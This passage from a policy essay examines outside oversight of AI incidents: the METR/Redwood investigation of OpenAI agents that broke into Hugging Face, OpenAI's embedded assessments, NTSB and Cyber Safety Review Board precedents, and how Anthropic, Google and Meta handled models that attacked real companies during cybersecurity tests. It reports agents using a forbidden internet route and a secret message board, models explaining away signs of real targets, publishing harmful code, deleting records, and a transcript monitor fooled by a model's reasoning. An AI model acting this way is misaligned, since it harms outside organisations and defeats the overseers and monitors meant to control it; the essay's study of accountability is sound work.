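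Critics object that no investigation on such terms can be independent. A reviewer who needs the company's permission to enter, see data and return after the next incident has a reason to go easy on the company. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that in a truly independent investigation, OpenAI would not have the final say over much of what investigators examined. The article is mainly about later agreements, but it also cites the six days and the reliance on AI analysts as weaknesses of the summer's work. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

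The investigators acknowledge in a footnote to their report that they knew a critical account might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims. They also credit OpenAI with answering questions openly and sharing more data on request.

The reviewers' account of the agents seems trustworthy on the whole, partly because they describe so many of its weaknesses themselves. The narrow list of questions probably did more to protect OpenAI than any softening of the answers. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had already disclosed the agents' secret message board at a security conference on August 5, so it risked little by letting outsiders study the board. It would have been more awkward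 for OpenAI if the reviewers had asked why staff let the evaluation continue after the June 27 alert, or whether the planned repairs would work.

OpenAI published its own report, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day, and wrote in it that the outside assessment had informed its analysis. The investigators had not seen the report before it came out, and checking its claims was outside their scope, so their work is not evidence for what OpenAI wrote about its repairs.

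### Patches that the reviewers had not tested

In a separate engagement more closely related to the repairs, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents from July 21 to August 11. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report, says the researchers could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site, and the devices it lent them never left the building.

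The reviewers described the weaknesses they found in a 61-page report to OpenAI. The public got a broad summary on October 22. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed. These terms were stricter than those for the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes.

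OpenAI may have good grounds for treating these findings as closed in its own records, since its engineers have the full report and can test the patches. Outsiders have only the company's statement, which covers only production safeguards, so they cannot tell how many weaknesses fell outside that category or what OpenAI did about them. An overseer keeping a public list of findings would have to leave these findings open, marked as repaired according to the developer but not independently tested.

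A retest would probably take much less time than the original search, since the reviewers already know where the weaknesses were. It would have to cover the current system, because the reviewers assessed monitoring as it stood on or before July 21, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. An expansion can make an old weakness irrelevant or spread it to new parts of the system.

Keeping the details secret is reasonable, because a published description of a weakness could help an attacker, or an agent that finds it online. Reuters also reported in October that AI companies feared evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. But a statement that the reviewers had retried their attacks, and that every attack now failed, would reveal very little.

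### A written reply in 2025

OpenAI had answered an outside reviewer more fully the year before, when it was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify. Its researchers trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. METR reviewed their method before the release. OpenAI asked for proposals it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent.

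OpenAI told METR which recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. It also described these decisions in the model card, the document published with a model's release. OpenAI counted nine adopted recommendations, while METR lists eight as implemented. The difference may be one that METR classed as partially addressed.

METR then read OpenAI's published paper to see what had changed. For example, METR had asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI found that an earlier version of the test had overstated the models' performance, so it corrected the test and ran all the models again.

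One urgent request remained in dispute. METR wanted clear criteria for deciding when a model reaches the "High" level of dangerous capability, and OpenAI replied that it used "a holistic process". METR raised the matter again after the paper appeared. OpenAI then said it had set internal thresholds for biological and chemical risks in advance, but did not share them. METR recorded the recommendation as only partially addressed, and readers of its account can see the exchange and why METR remained dissatisfied.

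This was easier than checking a security repair, because the recommendations mostly concerned experiments that OpenAI already planned to describe in a paper, and METR checked the paper rather than the company's systems. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's account, and had METR remove a comparison with a confidential draft. But the format would suit the monitoring review well. OpenAI could number the weaknesses, give the status of each, and explain any decision not to fix one, without describing how the weaknesses worked.

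### The agreements of November

On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four organisations whose researchers would work inside the company for longer periods. The tasks and terms differ by organisation.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive the people who oversee them, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its subject as subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment or control, or that of its successors. The team will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo plans two public reports.

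METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the arrangement, under which METR can set its own priorities within the run, question saved versions of the model, and read monitoring records. This access makes METR better placed to study how misbehaviour develops in training, which the August investigation could not address. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on another assessment of the monitors, which would be an obvious opportunity to retest the summer's patches.

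Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December examining the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating in its models. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer), will monitor training runs and help find the causes of unwanted behaviour. OpenAI says Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may help OpenAI fix its models, but somebody else should then check the fixes.

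Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed published terms. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If it disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

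Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was internal. If Transluce found similar tendencies in another such model, the committee would receive the full findings, but Transluce could not share them with the public. The committee could then press for a repair, but outsiders could not tell whether it had.

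Apollo's access is also limited to agreed claims, models and periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says that OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. The same rule applies when OpenAI redacts confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

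Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls attestation, or if Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer says that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo could check the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm the statement, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule guards against rumour and misunderstanding, but it also means that a reviewer who hears of a failure that left no records must rely on the company to confirm it.

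The table compares these agreements with the two engagements of the summer.

| Term | Hugging Face investigation | Monitoring review | Embedded assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation | OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI gave access to METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Payment | None, but about $400,000 in free use of models | Not reported | None for Transluce; OpenAI covers its computing costs |
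| Time | Six days over three visits | July 21 to August 11 | Four months for Apollo Research; six weeks for Transluce |
| Scope | Seven questions about events from June 26 to July 13 | The monitoring system as it stood on or before July 21 | Alignment and safeguards in training and internal use |
| Access | About 1,300 transcripts, message-board data and interviews with nine researchers | Code, documents and some technical staff, under escort | Selected models, records and staff, varying by assessor |
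| Redaction | OpenAI could remove non-public information; METR could say if this mattered | OpenAI could redact; reviewers could not independently disclose the redactions | OpenAI can redact; Apollo Research and Transluce can explain the effect |
| Right to publish | Full report, after redaction | Broad summary only | Public reports; Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI's duty to respond | None in METR's account of the terms | None reported | None in Transluce's published terms |
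| Right to recheck repairs | None; repairs were out of scope | None reported | None in Transluce's published terms; it plans a fuller assessment in early 2027 |

### The dispute over employee-level access

On September 12, following a similar pledge by Anthropic, Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the November terms fall far short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seem to be free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's researchers can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they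 must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors may ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

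That may be true, but it differs from Altman's claim. Transluce, which has reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In October, METR had said that ideal access for experiments on unreleased models would be comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions and would include the training code. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote quoted by Mother Jones that METR's first assessment will be "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

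The missing Slack access would matter in a case like the June 27 alert. If the on-call staff wrote down their reasons for letting the evaluation continue, they probably did so in a message to a colleague. An assessor could still interview the staff involved if OpenAI approved them, but people's memories of a decision tend to change once they know how it turned out.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI set it up voluntarily and the evaluators are credible, but he concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI did not mention that pledge in its announcement. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company linking the assessments to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September. Mowshowitz thinks the assessments plausibly satisfy the accord, and hopes that OpenAI will build on the pilot to provide the access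 Altman promised.

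## Investigators who cannot give orders: air accidents and the Microsoft email breach

METR's researchers spent six days at OpenAI on terms the company set. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, doesn't need a company's permission to investigate. Federal law lets its investigators enter an accident site, inspect equipment and records, and issue subpoenas (demands for documents or testimony that a court can enforce). But the NTSB cannot order anyone to fix what it finds. It publishes recommendations and follows up on them, often for years.

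### How the NTSB follows up

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page describes the case of a DHC-3 Otter seaplane that dived into the water near Mutiny Bay, Washington, on September 4, 2022, killing all ten people aboard. Investigators found that a nut in the mechanism that controls the aircraft's pitch had unscrewed in flight because a lock ring was missing. The NTSB sent three recommendations to the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada. The company changed its manual to require mechanics to fit a new ring whenever they repair or dismantle the part, clarified the assembly instructions, and warned operators about unapproved seals that made the part harder to assemble. The NTSB closed all three recommendations on April 15, 2026, more than three and a half years after the crash.

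Each recommendation goes to a named body, such as a manufacturer, a union or a regulator. The secretary of transportation, whose department includes the main transport regulators, must reply in writing within 90 days of receiving one. The secretary must state whether the department will carry it out in full, in part or not at all, and give reasons for any refusal. Manufacturers and airlines have no legal duty to reply, although the NTSB asks them to. The NTSB then lists the recommendation's status in a public database as open or closed and as acceptable or unacceptable.

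Staff judge progress mainly from what recipients send them. In the seaplane case they could confirm that the manual had changed, but that doesn't prove every mechanic follows it. This check is weaker than setting off a test alert at three in the morning, but people outside the company carry it out.

Companies often make safety changes before the NTSB makes a formal recommendation. The agency counted 356 such "safety actions" in 2025, compared with 131 new recommendations. For example, after a streetcar derailed in Somerville, Massachusetts, in October 2024, investigators couldn't establish why its operator had passed a double red signal, because the streetcar had no cameras. They raised this with the transit authority, which began fitting cameras to all its streetcars in April 2025.

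### What the 82% acceptance rate counts

The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* states that recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations the agency has closed since 1967. The figure excludes open recommendations, however long a recipient has ignored them. The NTSB also classes a closure as acceptable when the recipient chose a different remedy that satisfied the agency.

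The acceptance rate has hardly changed in decades. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives 80.5% for 1988 and 82.2% for 2008. But a bad year can have little effect on a figure that covers everything since 1967. For 2025 alone, the annual report lists 113 acceptable closures and 12 unacceptable ones, or about 90% acceptable. The NTSB's website lists 67 and 9 for the same year, or 88%, and neither source explains the difference. Even 113 acceptable closures is well below the annual average of 188 for 2021 to 2025.

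Recommendations that the NTSB closes as acceptable may also have required very little. After an anchor struck an oil pipeline off California in 2021, the NTSB asked the pipeline regulator to issue a bulletin promoting safety management systems. The regulator issued it in March 2025, and the NTSB listed the recommendation among those adopted, although the bulletin did not require pipeline companies to do anything.

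Regulators have a worse record than the overall rate suggests. The annual report gives these figures for 2025:

| Recipient | Closed as acceptable | Closed as unacceptable | Still open with an unacceptable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 62 |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 38 |
| All Transportation Department bodies and the Coast Guard | 36 | 7 | 197 |

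Journalists who examined longer periods found a similar pattern. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* reports that nearly a quarter of the NTSB's recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration since 2000 were either closed as unacceptable or replaced by a new one after another crash. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) cites a journalism centre's finding that the Federal Railroad Administration had acted on five of 81 safety recommendations.

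### The regulator's power to order

In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives the orders. It can suspend or revoke the certificates that pilots, mechanics and airlines need in order to work, impose fines, and require owners to inspect or modify a type of aircraft. Anyone who loses a certificate can appeal to the NTSB's judges, who can overturn some FAA orders even though the NTSB cannot order repairs itself.

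A 2024 accident shows the advantage of keeping the two agencies separate. On January 5, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon, leaving eight people with minor injuries. The FAA grounded similar aircraft the next day. The NTSB, which took until June 2025 to finish its investigation, found that the aircraft had left Boeing's factory without four bolts meant to hold the panel in place. The NTSB blamed Boeing's training and supervision, and named the FAA's ineffective oversight of Boeing as a contributing cause. The FAA could hardly have judged its own oversight impartially, a problem Congress had foreseen in 1974 when it moved the NTSB out of the Transportation Department to make it fully independent.

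The drawback became clear after January 29, 2025, when an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Within 37 days, the NTSB found that a helicopter route ran too close to one runway's approach path and issued two urgent recommendations. The transportation secretary acted on them immediately. The full investigation ended in January 2026 with 50 recommendations. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*, the board found that the FAA's failure to carry out earlier recommendations on avoiding collisions contributed to the accident.

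The NTSB also had to lobby Congress. The NTSB (2026) objected in a letter to House committees that February that a proposed law, the ALERT Act, would leave out many of its recommendations, including one that the FAA require a collision-warning technology called ADS-B In. The bill's sponsors met the agency and revised the text. In a March statement, the NTSB (2026) noted that the new version would require action by the FAA and by the transportation and defence departments. Yet WTOP's *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress* (2026) reported that on July 27 the NTSB's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, complained that "we are no closer today" to addressing many of the safety gaps. Changing a helicopter route was probably the easy part, since new equipment for whole fleets costs much more and the NTSB's reputation and database do not provide the money.

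### Fifty-one years to stop a train

Positive train control compares a train's position and speed with the signals and limits ahead, and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. Its history in the United States began in August 1969, when two commuter trains collided head-on in Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. The NTSB recommended that the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) look into automatic train control. It repeated the advice after later accidents and in 1990 put the idea on its first "most wanted" list of safety improvements. The FRA could have required the system by regulation, but calculated that it would cost far more than the accidents it would prevent.

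On September 12, 2008, a commuter train driver who had been texting passed a red signal in Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train. Twenty-five people died. Congress passed the Rail Safety Improvement Act within weeks, and the president signed it on October 16. The act required positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or certain toxic chemicals.

The railways fell behind schedule. In May 2015 an Amtrak train derailed in Philadelphia after taking a curve at more than twice the speed limit, killing eight people. The new system was not yet working on that stretch of track. That October, Congress extended the deadline to 2018, with possible further extensions to the end of 2020. The FRA announced on December 29, 2020, that the system was running on every line that needed it.

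Over four decades, the NTSB's investigations had shown that drivers kept making similar mistakes and that the same remedy would have prevented many of the crashes. This made the law much easier to write, so Congress could act in 2008, more than a year before the NTSB finished its report on Chatsworth. But only the statute legally required the railways to spend the money by a set date, and Congress could also move that date.

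### The Microsoft email breach

The Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to investigate major computer intrusions, much as the NTSB investigates crashes. The board, made up of senior officials and security experts from private companies, had no subpoena power. Representative Andrew Garbarino pointed out at a June hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2024) that it had no basis in statute and could get only what companies chose to provide.

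The Cyber Safety Review Board's third review, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), concerned an intrusion in May and June 2023. A hacking group linked to the Chinese government got into the Microsoft email accounts of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. According to the review, the hackers held a digital signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016, which let them forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but after an outage that year it stopped replacing such keys by hand, and it had not finished a system to replace them automatically. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but another flaw let the hackers use it to get into business and government accounts. The State Department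 discovered the intrusion using detailed logs that it had paid Microsoft extra for.

Even without legal powers, the board got Microsoft to correct the public record. In September 2023, Microsoft published a statement saying that the hackers had probably found the key in a file saved when a system crashed. It later established that it had no such file containing the key. Microsoft admitted the error to the board in November but did not correct its statement until March 12, 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. The correction mattered to customers because Microsoft did not know how the hackers had obtained the key, so it could not be sure that it had closed the way in.

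The board addressed 16 of its 25 recommendations to Microsoft or to cloud providers in general, and the other nine to government agencies, standards bodies and large companies. It wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a reform plan with specific dates, and to consider putting security ahead of new features until the company had made substantial improvements. It asked cloud providers to replace keys frequently and automatically, and to give customers security logs at no extra charge.

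Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Admits Security Failings Allowed China to Access US Government Emails* quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, telling the House hearing that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report "without equivocation or hesitation". He counted the same 16 recommendations as applying to Microsoft and said it was acting on all of them.

Committee members were less easily satisfied. In May 2024, the month after the review came out, Microsoft had promised to make security its top priority and also announced Recall, a feature that stored regular snapshots of a user's screen. It changed the feature after security and privacy experts objected. Representative Seth Magaziner asked about a new plan to tie a third of the "individual performance" part of senior executives' bonuses to security. Smith guessed this part was 15 or 20% of their cash pay, which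 would make the security share about 5 to 7%.

### What became of the 25 recommendations

Microsoft reports its repairs under the Secure Future Initiative, a programme it started in November 2023, before the board finished its review. TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report* describes a new governance council of deputy security chiefs and links many of the changes to the board's findings. By April 2025, Microsoft claimed to have put in the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months, according to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025). A Microsoft progress page listed five of the programme's 28 objectives as nearing completion and 12 as having made significant progress, with work continuing on the other 11.

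That is a very large effort, if the figures are right. But the 28 objectives are Microsoft's own, and they don't correspond one for one to the board's recommendations. A customer who wants to know whether Microsoft now keeps its key logs for as long as the board advised has to search for the answer. The programme also has no obvious end. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) wrote on the page for its latest progress report that the work "evolves continuously as the risk landscape changes". Although security work does go on indefinitely, an outsider should be able to find out when a particular repair is finished.

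The board had seen the need for someone else to check. Its seventh recommendation was that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the government's civilian cyber-defence agency, should ask the major cloud companies every year which security practices they had adopted and publish the results, including any refusals to answer. This would have been a modest substitute for the NTSB's database, but CISA does not appear to have published such a review.

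Congress applied some pressure instead. Representative Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that any company obstructing a future investigation would hasten proposals to give the board stronger powers. The government was also an important customer, but it could not easily switch suppliers. Thompson said Microsoft supplied about 85% of the productivity software used by federal agencies.

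In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members, who were then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks, along with the members of its other advisory committees. The department did not need Congress's approval because no statute had established the board. The recommendations to Microsoft were still on record, and Microsoft kept reporting on its programme. But the members had spent seven months investigating the breach and had pressed Microsoft until it corrected its account, and they no longer had any official standing to ask what had happened since.

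### An investigation board for AI

*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a policy memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, points out that no federal law requires AI companies to report incidents involving their internal models. The memo proposes standard reporting rules and more government capacity to verify the reports. It also lists questions for Congress to ask OpenAI, including whether the company had rules for escalating such incidents and whether staff followed them. It doesn't propose an NTSB-style board, which could demand the answers by subpoena.

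Most legislative effort has likewise gone into reporting. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed that Congress create a voluntary national hub for AI incident reports. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the House on June 25, would require companies to notify the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering certain dangerous incidents, according to PYMNTS. In the most serious cases, the department would have 48 hours to inform Congress.

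Such a law might have helped at OpenAI. In late May, a team there noticed agents using a forbidden route to the internet. If that counted as an attempt to evade human oversight, one of the bill's categories, a report would have been due in early June, more than a month before the intrusion into Hugging Face. The Commerce Department would still have needed someone to establish why the agents were using the route and to judge OpenAI's fix.

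Another bill, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, would create a confidential channel for developers and members of the public to report incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the bill does not protect employees who use the channel. An engineer who knew that a claimed repair had never been made could tell the government, but might lose their job for it. Confidential reports would also do little to help outsiders follow a repair.

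The experience of the two American boards suggests that Congress should establish an AI investigation board by statute, so that a department cannot dismiss it, and give it subpoena power and a public database of recommendations. The board would also need the power, which the NTSB lacks, to require developers to reply to its recommendations. The 90-day duty to reply to the NTSB falls on the transportation secretary because the department's regulators can order changes, but AI has no equivalent of the FAA. The board would produce reliable findings and make a developer's refusal harder to forget, but developers could still refuse, and somebody else would have to compel the repair.

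One objection is that too few people have the necessary expertise, and AI companies can pay them far more than a government agency can. The NTSB has a similar difficulty with aircraft, so manufacturers and airlines lend engineers to its investigations while its own staff remain in charge. The Cyber Safety Review Board drew members from industry and, according to Magaziner, recused Microsoft's competitors from the findings and recommendations. An AI board could borrow experts too, but it would still need enough permanent staff to notice when one was protecting an employer, which would be expensive.

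Companies would also worry about trade secrets, but an investigator can see evidence without publishing it. Federal law bars the NTSB from releasing cockpit voice recordings, though the agency can publish the relevant parts of a transcript. Google, Amazon and Oracle told the Cyber Safety Review Board how they protected their login systems, and the board published short descriptions that customers could use. AI investigators could read training code and logs on a developer's premises. Copies of the models themselves should stay where they are, because a government office holding several of them would be an attractive target for thieves.

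The most serious difficulty is how quickly models change. The NTSB usually takes several years to close a recommendation, and in that time a developer may replace the model at fault several times. Still, several of the failures in the Hugging Face case had little to do with a particular model. Isolated agents could reach a shared service with internet access, and staff who saw warnings did not pass them on. Faults like these can remain dangerous for years, as Microsoft's neglect of an old key did, so recommendations about them would still be useful after the next release.

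Faults that come from training would need different treatment. A developer might stop one model from probing its sandbox and then train another that does it again. The board could direct its recommendations at training and testing procedures, close them only for the models it had checked, and reopen them for a new model. The board would have to work much faster than the Cyber Safety Review Board did on Microsoft. A better precedent is the NTSB, which issued two urgent recommendations on the Washington helicopter route ten months before its investigation ended.

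## Anthropic, Google and Meta: how rivals handled similar failures

The United States has no investigation board for AI, so nobody had the job of warning other developers after the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI's public statement of July 21, 2026 prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic began the search two days later and found that its models had also broken into outside organisations. Models from Google and Meta had done the same. All three companies had hired Irregular, a small testing company in Tel Aviv, whose test environment had an unintended internet connection.

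The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises set in fictional scenarios. As in ExploitGym, a model had to break into a target and retrieve a flag.

### Anthropic corrects itself

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, dates almost every step. Staff began the search on July 23 and stopped all cyber evaluations that day. By July 24 they had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. On July 27 they notified Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations. They reached two, and neither had noticed anything. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the organisations.

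Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the access open. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could search. Of the three models involved, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and continued. Claude Mythos 5 saw signs that it was on the real internet, explained them away, and published harmful code that ran on 15 outside systems. An unreleased research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. In July, Anthropic considered this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

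On August 31 Anthropic described its repairs in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It added an automatic filter that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved its riskier internal tests into stronger sandboxes. Internal cyber evaluations had stopped only briefly, and external ones had also resumed by then, under new rules for every organisation that tests unreleased Claude models with reduced safeguards.

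Under these rules, testers cut off internet access by default and check that it is off before each evaluation. They tell the model which systems are in scope, monitor it live, and confirm that each task has a solution. The last rule addresses a problem OpenAI had in ExploitGym. Anthropic asked testers to commit to the rules but did not explain how it would check compliance.

Nolan (2026), a Fortune reporter, wrote that Anthropic was the second of the leading AI companies to reveal a training pause, after OpenAI. Anthropic paused only part of its training, suspending its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it built a filter for them. By August 31 most reinforcement learning was running again, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better filter. Anthropic did not give exact dates for the restarts.

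Anthropic also wrote that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The effort began in early April, and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer, before Anthropic knew of any intrusion. Anthropic conceded that the effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies.

On September 9, Anthropic corrected its July account in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) to add a fourth incident, which happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July search had missed the records of it, and staff found them in August while collecting transcripts for METR's upcoming investigation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

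Anthropic also withdrew part of its explanation. In July, it had largely taken at face value the models' statements that they were in a simulation. Its researchers later re-ran the models from various points in the transcripts and changed the evidence in front of them. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the signs of a real target were clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous. The research model, which had stopped by itself in the real incident, continued its attack in most of the re-runs. Anthropic now sees two alignment failures in the incidents: biased reasoning, and a reckless willingness to cause harm to finish a task. The assessment also discloses that Opus 4.7 deleted its target's records, which the July post had not mentioned.

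Anthropic, like OpenAI, tested its repairs against the recorded incidents. The new live filters caught the behaviour reliably. Another monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic published that result voluntarily, so outsiders can see which repair needs more work. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports much lower rates of misconduct for even newer models in a different Anthropic test.

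METR's terms at Anthropic are better than those it had at OpenAI in the summer. Employees may share confidential information, and METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. Its November 5 report on Anthropic covered the pace of the company's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the report is separate from the incident investigation.

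Representative Greg Casar (2026) sent Anthropic a list of questions on August 10, and on September 2 he called its reply insufficient. Anthropic withheld the logs he asked for and, by his account, did not fully answer most of the questions. He still wanted to know how often models used inside the company had exceeded their limits in the past year, when staff had to report such events to leadership, and whether the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic disclosed a fourth a week later. Casar set a deadline of September 15 for full answers, but such a letter does not oblige a company to reply.

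### Google stays silent for seven weeks

Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies in May. One of them shared its name with the fictional company in the test. Irregular told Google in late July, and Google informed the three companies and the federal authorities but not the public. Google confirmed the incidents on September 18, about seven weeks after Irregular's warning. According to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, it did so only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them.

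Google argued in its defence that the intrusions had done no damage, and compared them to a bug bounty, in which a company rewards outsiders for reporting weaknesses in its systems. The comparison is poor because a company that runs a bug bounty has invited people to look, and these three had not invited Gemini.

Google also said that Gemini stopped each time it identified that it had reached a real company. Yeni Şafak's *Google confirms AI model breached three real companies in May test* reports that Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, concluded that "the model acted appropriately". Jack Cable, who runs the security start-up Corridor, replied that models were exceeding their limits and carrying out real cyberattacks. Anthropic's research model also stopped in its incident, and Anthropic learned only from re-running it that this may have been luck. Gemini may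 well have shown restraint, but Google would need to do similar tests to be confident that the model would stop again.

The fix that Google described was mainly to the testing processes of its partner, Irregular. In Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, Adkins says that Google worked with Irregular on the changes. Neither Eastern Eye nor Gulf News mentions a pause, a change to Google's own monitoring or an outside review. Google did not name the affected companies or the version of Gemini.

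### Meta promises a full account

Meta disclosed its case on August 5, six weeks before Google. Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, a Romanian report based on CNBC's, quotes a spokesperson as saying that Meta had learned of the incident from Irregular, was investigating, and would publish a full retrospective once it had established the facts. Meta also said that its model had not escaped from a secure environment or carried out an advanced attack, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

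The date of Meta's incident is uncertain. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) dates all the incidents to May, but this cannot be right for Anthropic's, which go back to January. Meta's statement, as Antena 3 reports it, mentions no corrective action.

| | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of events | January 2026, and from April | May 2026 | May 2026, according to Constantin |
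| When the company knew | July 24 for three incidents; it found the records of the fourth in August | Late July, from Irregular | Late July, from Irregular |
| Public disclosure | July 30; September 9 for the fourth | September 18 | August 5 |
| Who made it public | Anthropic | The Wall Street Journal, then Google | Meta |
| Stated cause | Unintended internet access; later also biased reasoning and recklessness | Unintended internet access; a fictional target with a real company's name | A fault in Irregular's test environment |
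| Corrective actions | Paused tests and some training; new filters, stronger sandboxes and rules for testers | Worked with Irregular on its testing processes | An investigation; no repair in the reported statement |
| Outside check | METR has agreed to investigate; no findings found | None reported | None reported |
| Still unreported | Names of the organisations; exact restart dates | Names of the companies; version of Gemini | Details of the incident and any repairs |

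### Who owned the fix

A fourth customer, OpenAI, had the same problem. In a post quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), OpenAI wrote that its model had broken into a real website during one of Irregular's tests because the fictional target's name matched a real domain.

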